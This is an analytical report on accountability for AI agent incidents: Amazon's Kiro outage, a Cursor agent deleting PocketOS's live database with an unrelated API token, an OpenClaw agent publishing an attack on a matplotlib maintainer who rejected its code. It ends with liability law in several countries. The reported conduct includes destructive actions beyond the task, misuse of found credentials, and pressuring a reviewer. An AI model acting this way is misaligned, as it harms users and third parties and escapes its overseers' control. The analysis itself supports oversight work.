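In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, also citing the newspaper, says that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second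 person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A Reuters report in The Standard places that region in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence.

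The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Both describe an engineer with too much access disrupting a live service while using an agent, and they differ mainly on whether the agent's involvement matters. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

As Amazon points out, an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer can hold excessive permissions for years without doing any harm, because deleting a live system to fix a fault would seem absurd. According to the Financial Times, the agent chose to do this. If so, excessive permissions are more dangerous with an agent than without one, even if the permissions are what needs fixing. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but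 it has not published the figures that would make this a good answer.

If Kiro asks before it acts by default, as Amazon says, then either somebody had turned the prompts off or an engineer approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving its steps. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but has not published it. If an engineer read a prompt announcing the deletion and clicked "yes", "user error" is a fair description. If there was no prompt, the first person to question is whoever allowed the agent to run without one on a live system.

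The engineer may not have misconfigured the access controls, either. People don't always know that their permissions are too broad, and Amazon hasn't said who set the engineer's. Blaming the "user" therefore risks turning the engineer into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of protecting its AI tools at its engineers' expense. Quinn, who has followed AWS for years, says the company usually handles outages well and can't recall it publicly demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage. Amazon's unusual response and its interest in selling Kiro are good reasons to read its account with care, but they aren't evidence of what happened in December. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times were anonymous, and some may have resented the pressure to use AI.

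The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The denial is therefore about which part of the company had the incident, and doesn't establish that there was only one.

### What Amazon's new review rule concedes

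After the December outage, AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). Amazon says it did this because it tries to learn from every incident, not because this one had a big impact. That is a reasonable policy, and critics who treated every new safeguard as an admission of fault would give companies a reason not to add any.

Still, the new peer review rule goes further than Amazon's explanation of the fault. If a misconfigured role had been the only problem, AWS could have corrected the role. Peer review protects against a person or agent with the right permissions and a bad plan. By requiring it, Amazon conceded that one engineer's judgement and whatever prompts Kiro displayed had not been enough to protect a live system.

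Amazon did not concede that AI was to blame, and the rule makes just as much sense for changes that people make by hand. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Amazon's engineers were also not unusual in working without a reviewer. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In it, 96% of developers did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

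The rule may also cover less than it appears to. The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the review applies to an agent's access. Suppose a colleague approves an engineer's access to production for an afternoon, and the engineer then starts an agent that deletes something. AWS's records would name the colleague as well as the engineer, but the colleague approved only the access and could say little about why the deletion happened.

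A later episode at Amazon shows the limits of relying on the engineer alone. Four serious incidents hit the company's retail website in one week in March 2026. Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The website had an outage even though a person stood between the AI and the live system. Amazon also said that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

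In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements could be true if the friction took another form, such as extra automated tests. The changes might then have become safer without more people approving them.

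By August, the team that runs Kiro's own servers had a clearer division of labour. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent investigated and wrote up a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the engineer on call then decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, and the team can put controls on the rest. An engineer who acts on such a diagnosis depends on it heavily, as Joan Pike depended on the summary in her prompt, but the engineer still chooses the specific remedy. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's engineers left that choice to Kiro in December.

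### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account of what the agent did:

1. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes.
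2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets programs send requests to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
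5. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds on Friday 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date. Crane wrote in a post the next day that people were arriving that Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a backup from three months earlier and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

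Railway recovered the data, according to a 27 April post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. The harm was therefore about three days without recent records, plus whatever business the rental companies lost in that time. That is serious for a small firm, but much less so than the permanent loss Crane had feared.

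### A safeguard that Railway left out of its API

Railway already had a checkpoint for this kind of mistake. Anyone who deleted a volume through its web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any valid request, and that the API responded to the agent as it would have to a script.

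Railway knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the API and lost a live database. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API's documentation warned of permanent deletion. The customer took the blame and didn't mention an agent, so the gap put human users at risk too.

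After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same grace period, as an employee confirmed in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. The change was working by August, but it confused people. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer repeated the same deletion several times because the volume stayed in the list during the 48-hour grace period.

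A delay of this kind gives people time to notice a deletion but doesn't require anyone's approval. Railway also emails the customer a link for restoring the volume. That would probably have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Crane wants a stronger check, one that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a confirmation by text message to a person. Having the user type "DELETE" in a box wouldn't be enough, since an agent can do that too. Confirmation by text message would also identify who agreed to the deletion, whereas under the delay the volume disappears after two days if nobody does anything.

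### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the answer as a written confession, calling it "the agent on the record". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken "every principle" it was given.

The AI's explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. When asked why it did something, a language model produces text that fits the conversation so far, and an apology that goes through the rules one by one fits well after a disaster. Reed and colleagues' warning about models' accounts of their own reasoning applies here, and Futurism also cautions that Crane's story relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

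Crane's claim that the agent listed the exact rules it had broken is too strong. One instruction quoted in the answer was never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent sent its request to Railway without using git, although the instruction's purpose clearly covers deleting a database.

Parts of the agent's answer are still useful because people can check them. Railway published the same deletion command that Crane did, so the request is not in doubt. A record of the session would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The agent also said that the volume might have been shared between environments, which Crane or Railway could look up. Sharing would help explain how a task in staging reached the live data. An investigator can use the "confession" as a list of things to verify, except for the claim that the agent "guessed", which nobody can check.

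### Who contributed to the PocketOS deletion

Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway's share is large because it had already built the safeguard but left it out of the API. It was also promoting a way for AI agents to connect to its platform, and Crane says it had posted about this the day before the deletion. A company that invites agents to use its systems can no longer assume that whoever sends a request has thought about it.

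Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted and that nothing warned him how much access this one had. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. By his account, the narrower tokens limit which projects or environments a program can reach. Crane wanted a limit on what it can do there, for example a token that could change domains but not delete storage. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database, but even the narrowest token that could manage the live system's domains might also have been able to delete its volume.

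Crane's choices as the deployer also mattered. He kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and he had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He also relied on written instructions to stop the agent from doing anything destructive. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, which partly excuses storing it but is a poor excuse for the lack of outside backups. Whatever blame he deserves, he was answerable to the rental businesses, and he accordingly spent Saturday helping them rebuild their records.

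Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to assess because Crane doesn't say which run mode the agent was using. Run modes are Cursor's equivalent of Claude Code's permission modes. If Crane had let commands run automatically, nobody saw the deletion in advance. If somebody approved the command when prompted, PocketOS did have a checkpoint, but that person missed the danger. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" but identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer could have seen that it would delete something without realising that it was the live database.

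According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments, which would give a customer good reason to expect protection. Yet Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the mode in which a classifier checks commands a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". The second description is more honest, and a customer who had read only the first could fairly ask Cursor to explain the difference.

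Anthropic supplied the model that deleted a volume without being asked. It has described a similar overreach in which its own agent deleted shared branches, so it can't call this kind of error unforeseeable. But Anthropic didn't choose the token, the backups or the run mode. Crane left the model's share of responsibility for a later post, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was recovered.

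A better model might not have made the mistake, but the same mistake would have done PocketOS very little harm if the token had been suitably limited or there had been a 48-hour delay. Railway's and Crane's choices therefore matter most for preventing a repeat, though that doesn't settle how much each party should pay. Crane had contacted a lawyer before Railway recovered the data.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

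OpenClaw is software that lets people run their own AI agents. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

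The checkpoint on the code had worked, because Shambaugh reviewed the change and rejected it. But nobody checked the agent's blog, which it used to pressure him. If maintainers come to expect this, some may approve code to avoid trouble, which will make their approvals less reliable.

Shambaugh knew how such agents worked and could spend hours that day writing a reply, which he thinks prevented lasting damage to his reputation. He doubts that the next thousand people will be as prepared.

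The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told it to write a blog, to be able to read about its work there instead of receiving messages. When the agent did report a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said nobody had reviewed the attack before it went online. After the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

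By the operator's account, a checkpoint was available and the operator chose not to use it. The agent was already reporting back, and a minute's reading would have shown that the post attacked a named person. Reading the blog later was a poor substitute, because by then everyone else could read it too.

The operator also published the agent's "soul document", a plain text file that sets its personality and that the agent can edit. The file included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks used to get around a model's safety training. An operator could easily have written or overlooked these lines without expecting them to lead to an attack on anyone. But somebody who gives an agent a combative personality and a public blog has good reason to check what it publishes.

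### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each.

- The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval (75%). It was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. It researched and wrote faster than a person could have, made obvious factual errors, and later posted an apology. Within this explanation, Shambaugh leaves open whether the operator wrote the combative lines in the soul document or the agent added them through its own edits.
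- The operator told the agent to attack, or saw the attack coming and approved it (20%). The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, waited six days to come forward, and may have invented the published account.
- A person wrote the post while pretending to be an AI, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand (5%). No agent was known to have done anything like this before, and people had often posed as bots on Moltbook, a site for AI agents.

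Shambaugh's odds are his personal judgement. The 59 hours of activity and the speed of the writing make it unlikely that a person did everything by hand. They are much weaker evidence that the operator wasn't directing the agent, since one short message would have been enough to start the attack. The agent's apology and its comments that corrective guidance came only afterwards fit the first explanation better, but an operator could have arranged those too. One commenter on Shambaugh's post thought the attack differed so much from the agent's usual tone that a person must have been prompting it.

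The complete messages between the operator and the agent and the edit history of the soul document would probably settle this. The operator published only a few messages and one version of the document, and nobody outside can confirm that they are genuine.

The operator is more to blame if they ordered the attack than if they failed to supervise the agent, but a person should answer for it either way. The operator set up the agent, gave it a blog and told it not to ask, so they should explain to Shambaugh what happened even if the agent acted on its own.

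### Why nobody could be held to account

Shambaugh could not demand that account because he didn't know who the operator was. The operator had answered some questions voluntarily but had not explained why the agent kept running after the attack. Shambaugh had a few clues about the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt.

Nobody else could fill this oversight gap. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent had nothing to lose and could not compensate anyone. In a GitHub comment, it argued that an operator has few ways to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. That is wrong, because an operator can also take away an agent's accounts or switch it off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the agent's GitHub account then became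 inactive.

The agent had worked in public, so Shambaugh could download its GitHub activity and plot it over the whole 59 hours. He had more detail about its actions than many companies have about their own agents' work, but he did not know who was running it.

That same week, the senior AI reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. According to The Shamblog, the publication admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to criticise, and more than 1,300 comments followed. AI had produced false material about Shambaugh in both cases, but this time the reporter and the publication had names and reputations to protect. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its owner.

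### Different gaps and their remedies

If the Financial Times is right, Amazon's engineers skipped an approval that their colleagues would normally have needed. An employer can fix that by applying the same rule to agents, provided a second person sees the planned change and is free to refuse it. This would reduce the risk and show who agreed to the change.

Such a rule would have helped PocketOS less, because a colleague who signed off a routine job in staging would have had no reason to expect a deletion in the live system. Railway's API had no approval step for that deletion, and only Railway could add one. Customers can still protect themselves with restricted tokens and separate backups.

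In the MJ Rathbun case, a delay before publication would have helped only if the operator had reviewed the pending post, and the operator had asked not to be bothered. An operator who expected to be identified might have read the post first, and Shambaugh would have known whom to ask for an explanation, but identifying the operator would not by itself have stopped the post.

| | Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | MJ Rathbun, February 2026 |
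|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checkpoint | A second person's approval of changes to a live system | A confirmation or delay before Railway deleted a volume | The operator's review of a post before publication |
| Why it was missing | Engineers could let the agent use their own permissions without a second approval, according to the Financial Times | Railway's API lacked the 48-hour delay that its dashboard had | The operator told the agent to respond without asking |
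| What the agent did | Reportedly deleted an environment in order to recreate it | Deleted the volume that held the live database | Published a personal attack on a maintainer |
| Harm | Reportedly 13 hours without Cost Explorer in one region | About three days without recent records, until Railway recovered the data | An attack on Shambaugh's reputation, and hours spent answering it |
| Who got the blame | Amazon blamed user error; Quinn criticised Amazon for blaming its engineers | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway admitted weaknesses in its API and token design | The operator, who remains anonymous and denies directing the attack |
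| What the evidence leaves open | Whether anyone approved the deletion, and who set the permissions | Which run mode Cursor was in, and why the agent chose to delete a volume | Who the operator is, and whether the agent acted alone |

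## Whom the law holds responsible when nobody approved the action

Amazon, Crane and Shambaugh all had to argue about blame without a clear record of anyone agreeing to what the agent did. Courts are used to deciding who is responsible without such a record. When a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay, even though no manager approved running the light. On this view, people can still be legally responsible for what an agent does without approval, because legal responsibility never depended on someone approving each action.

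Some lawyers doubt that AI fits the pattern. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many scholars regard AI as uniquely disruptive, and that people often say tort law, the law of civil wrongs, should not make developers and deployers pay for the harm AI does. Very few cases have tested either view.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case involves a chatbot rather than an agent. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction six days later. The airline refused because its policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel.

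In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, over an answer its chatbot gave a customer. Nobody at Air Canada had approved the answer, and Rivers didn't ask whether anyone had. He held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website and the airline had failed in its duty to take reasonable care over what the website told customers.

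Rivers wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and the case became famous for that argument. The airline's own argument was that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and it gave no reason why. It also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that could show careful testing or a relevant contract term might have done better.

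Moffatt also bought the tickets personally, so the chatbot's answer led to a loss only because a person acted on it. An agent that issues the wrong ticket by itself removes that step. This probably weakens the company's position, since it can no longer argue that the customer should have checked.

### The defence that California has barred

California Civil Code section 1714.46, which began as AB 316 and took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers everyone from the company that trained the model to the business that uses it.

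When California legislators took up a bill to bar the defence that an AI acted autonomously, there were no known examples of anyone using it successfully, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), acknowledged. The analysis gave one example of an attempt, Moffatt, taken from a news report that attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline itself.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about an AI at all. The enacted text expressly keeps open the three subjects they named. Suppose a car-rental business in California sued a software company in the position of PocketOS, whose agent had deleted the bookings. The software company couldn't answer that the agent did it alone. It could still argue that:

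- something else caused the loss (causation);
- nobody could reasonably have expected an agent to do such a thing (foreseeability);
- the hosting company was partly to blame for leaving out a delay (the comparative fault of others).

The software company might win even with no defence, because the rental business must first prove its claim. If the rental business sued for negligence, it would have to show that somebody was careless, and the fact that the agent took the action is not evidence of that. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

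The barred argument is also hard to distinguish from the permitted one. A defendant can't argue that the agent decided by itself but can argue that nobody could have foreseen its decision, and much the same evidence would support both arguments. The statute therefore rules out the crudest version of the responsibility gap, in which the defendant blames the machine, but it doesn't help a victim who can't find anyone who was careless.

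### A negligence claim over a returned heater

The fullest guidance for England and Wales is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates the final version to 7 July 2026. The statement doesn't bind any court, but judges will probably take it seriously because they have few decisions to follow. The taskforce concludes that existing law, mainly contract and negligence, can deal with most harm from AI.

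Suppose the shop from the refund case also lets its agent handle returned goods. A customer sends back an electric heater with a note saying it sparked. The agent files the return as "unwanted" and puts the heater back on sale. Another customer buys it, and it burns that customer's lodger. Joan Pike used to approve every resale, but the manager switched that step off in the spring.

The lodger has no contract with the shop, so she sues it for negligence. (She might also sue the heater's manufacturer, but that is a separate claim.) A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the taskforce's statement, lists what she has to establish:

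1. The shop owed her a duty of care. This is the easy part, since a business that sells electrical goods must consider the people who will use them. The taskforce expects the use of AI to make little difference here. A radiologist owes the patient a duty with or without software to help read the scan.
2. The shop breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable business would.
3. The breach caused her injury.
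4. Harm of this sort was foreseeable.

Her lawyer's obvious argument on the second point is that switching off Pike's approval was the careless act. Courts judge care partly by weighing a risk against the cost of reducing it. The American judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. English courts weigh similar factors without using the formula.

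Suppose the shop handles 20,000 returns a year, and the agent would put three dangerous items back on sale. Most buyers would notice the fault in time, so each item would cause £2,000 of harm on average. Pike needs 30 seconds for each approval, or about 167 hours a year, which costs £2,500 at £15 an hour. With so many prompts, she would catch one of the three and prevent £2,000 of harm. On these figures, the manager could reasonably decide that her approvals weren't worth keeping.

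A rule that holds back any return whose note mentions sparks, smoke or heat would stop 200 items a year. Having a colleague inspect each for ten minutes would cost £500 in total. If the rule caught all three dangerous items, it would prevent £6,000 of harm, so a reasonable shop would have had it. The manager's mistake was to remove a poor check without adding a better one where the danger was greatest.

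Removing the approvals could itself be careless in other circumstances, such as if the manager hadn't tested the agent first or kept the approvals off after it had resold a faulty kettle. The shop's own policy might also promise that a person checks all electrical returns. Corporate Compliance Insights warns American companies that plaintiffs may cite such policies as evidence of the care a business should have taken.

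The taskforce is stricter with professionals such as doctors and lawyers. It thinks a professional who does not oversee an AI's output, and so keeps no "human in the loop", is likely to be negligent. But it also thinks a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. A hospital that insisted on human review alone, after software had proved much better at finding tumours, might therefore be negligent.

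### Proving that the missing approval mattered

Even if the manager was careless to remove Pike's approval, the lodger must show that the removal caused her burn. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the careless act. If Pike would have clicked "approve" anyway, keeping the approval prompt would not have prevented the burn.

Oddly, the shop's best argument is that its old approvals were useless. Given the evidence about human reviewers, it might well be right, and the lodger has to prove that Pike would more probably than not have refused this resale. She has a much better chance if she relies on the missing rule, which would have caught the word "sparked" automatically. Her lawyer should therefore ask what reliable check the shop failed to use, as well as whether a person had stopped approving resales.

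Lost records make causation harder to prove, but they don't necessarily help the defendant. If the shop had deleted its logs, a court could draw inferences against it or treat the lodger's evidence more generously. The taskforce also suggests that experts could simulate an AI system with different inputs or safeguards. An expert could give the shop's agent the note about the sparking heater a thousand times and count how often it made the same mistake.

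The shop is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that it could not have foreseen the mistake. The taskforce, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on how autonomous the system was and how much supervision it had or should have had. As in Kiener's account of answerability, only the kind of mistake has to be foreseeable, and a shop can easily foresee that a dangerous return might be resold.

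### Why an agent's mistake differs from an employee's

Suppose instead that Pike was still approving resales, saw the note and carelessly clicked "approve". The shop would have to pay for her negligence even if it had trained her well and given her plenty of time. This is vicarious liability, which makes an employer legally responsible for wrongs that staff commit at work.

Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an AI is not a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong for which someone else could be vicariously liable. The Competition and Markets Authority compares agents with employees in consumer law, but the comparison doesn't extend to negligence. The lodger therefore has to find a careless human decision in the agent's design, testing or deployment.

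Removing Pike's approval can therefore affect liability, because the shop would have been automatically liable for Pike's carelessness. If the manager tested the agent properly, added the rule about sparks and watched the results, the agent might still miss the heater because the customer wrote "it went pop". The lodger would then probably recover nothing from the shop. Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the consultation had raised questions about this "liability gap", in which harm follows from a reasonable decision to deploy. The taskforce, quoted by Freshfields, says the risk of harm "lies where it falls" when nobody is at fault and no stricter rule applies.

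Several stricter rules narrow the gap in responsibility. A customer with a contract may not need to prove carelessness. Some organisations also owe duties that they can't delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. If a hospital's defective diagnostic software harms a patient, the hospital must compensate the patient even if it took every reasonable precaution, though it can then seek a contribution from the developer.

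Product liability helps less. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it probably covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing how the Act treats pure software. The European Union has extended its rules to software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Those rules compensate individuals for injury and certain other losses, so they would not cover a company whose agent deleted its business records.

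The size of the remaining gap depends on how often agents cause harm that careful deployers couldn't have prevented. Lavy argues that in most real examples someone decided to use AI, and that this decision causes the harm. This is convincing for a shop and its returns, but less so for groups of agents that act on one another's output. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce itself acknowledges that courts may struggle to impose liability on AI providers at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law.

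### When checking creates liability

The law gives some support to the idea that a company is safer not looking at what its agent does. In defamation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce considers a person more likely to count as the publisher of a statement if they manually reviewed the AI's output first. The case for treating MJ Rathbun's operator as the publisher of the attack on Scott Shambaugh would have been stronger if the operator had read it and let it go online.

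Reed and colleagues see the same incentive in regulation. A firm that monitors closely creates evidence of what it knew and when, which a regulator can use against it, while a firm that barely monitors can claim ignorance. They add that bias discovered under one regulator's rules might also count as a breach under several others'.

But the incentive not to check is weaker than it looks. In a negligence case, the court also considers what the defendant *should* have known, so deliberate ignorance can itself be negligent. A company that uses an AI to publish statements in the course of business is also more likely to count as their publisher, whether or not anyone at the company reads them. And a company that never checks will have more accidents to pay for. Someone who runs an agent as a hobby has less reason to worry about this, especially if nobody can identify them.

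### Who knows and controls what in the supply chain

The shop didn't build its agent, and companies it has never dealt with may have contributed to the burn. Reed and colleagues divide the supply chain into three main parties. They call the shop the "user", though we have called it the deployer so far, and they use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular purpose. The EU's AI Act uses another set of names.

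| Party in the heater case | Name in Reed and colleagues | Name in the AI Act | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Developer | Provider | The model's limitations and known failures | How a particular shop will use it |
| Vendor of the returns agent | Deployer | Downstream provider | How it adapted the model for retailers | Some of the model's weaknesses, and the shop's exact plans |
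| The shop | User | Deployer | Its goods, its customers and what an error could do | Weaknesses that the other two found or created |

Suppose the developer knew that its model sometimes overlooks a detail at the end of a long note. The vendor gave the agent three categories for returns, "unwanted", "wrong size" and "damaged in transit", and none for dangerous goods, because it assumed that a person would approve each resale. The shop switched off that approval without knowing that the model sometimes overlooks details. Each company could defend its own choice as reasonable, but together these choices put a sparking heater back on sale.

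Reed and colleagues argue that nobody in such a chain has both the knowledge and the control that regulation expects of the business at the end of it. Companies keep some of the knowledge confidential, and nobody knows about some of the risks because they appear only when the parts work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the shop primarily responsible but also assess the others by what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

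The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may already owe a duty of care under English negligence law if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for people to detect. The vendor of the returns agent fits that description fairly well. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it couldn't foresee.

If several parties were careless, a court may hold each one liable even if its mistake alone would not have caused the harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, describe the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI. Both negligently discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution over a harmful threshold. A court can hold each liable for materially contributing to the damage. English courts have mostly used this principle in industrial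 disease and medical negligence cases, so its use for AI remains a prediction.

### How far a contract can move the loss

The taskforce expects companies in a supply chain to divide the cost of AI harm mainly through contracts. The vendor can promise that the agent will meet a certain standard, agree to cover the shop's losses, or cap what it will pay.

The contract mostly decides which company ends up paying, and it doesn't bind the lodger, who didn't sign it. If the shop was negligent, it must compensate her in full, and only then can it seek reimbursement from the vendor. A term that makes the shop responsible for "all actions" of the agent may leave it with the whole bill, but it doesn't stop the lodger from suing the vendor directly. If the shop goes bankrupt, she may be left with only a claim against the vendor, whose carelessness she would have to prove separately.

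English law also stops a business from using a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it allows some other exclusions only if they are reasonable. Within those limits, bargaining power matters a great deal. A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" between customers who want promises about how the agent will behave and model suppliers who offer few.

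The shop could ask for information instead of money, such as a list of known failures. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work well by itself, because suppliers guard their secrets and a buyer may not know what to ask. Regulators can give buyers more bargaining power. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the firms it regulates to make sure that companies doing important outsourced work for them disclose relevant problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms, but a coat shop has no such rule to rely on.

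### Named managers in British finance

British finance comes closer than most industries to settling who is responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm assigns areas of its business to named senior managers, who are personally accountable for them. If a breach occurs in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

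The regime does not depend on these managers approving every action. The head of a bank's lending business doesn't read each loan application, whether a clerk or an agent decides it. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly refuses hundreds of loans. The regulator would know at once which manager to question, and could ask what tests the manager demanded, what limits the agent had and what happened after the first complaints. Good answers might clear the manager of any breach, because the regime makes the manager answerable without a presumption of blame.

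*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined whether this still works as AI takes on more tasks. The FCA's board requested the review, which drew on 140 written submissions. It uses the same five human roles as Feng and colleagues. Mills agrees with most respondents that the regime works well for the first three, from operator to consultant. The review finds an "emerging pressure point" where people only approve or observe. The regulator may then be unable to identify who was really responsible for an outcome, and the manager responsible on paper may lack meaningful control.

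The strain starts while a person still approves actions, so a bank that keeps its approval prompts mainly to protect its senior managers may get less protection than it expects. Mills also points to model drift, in which a system's behaviour changes over time, so steps that were reasonable in January may be inadequate by June.

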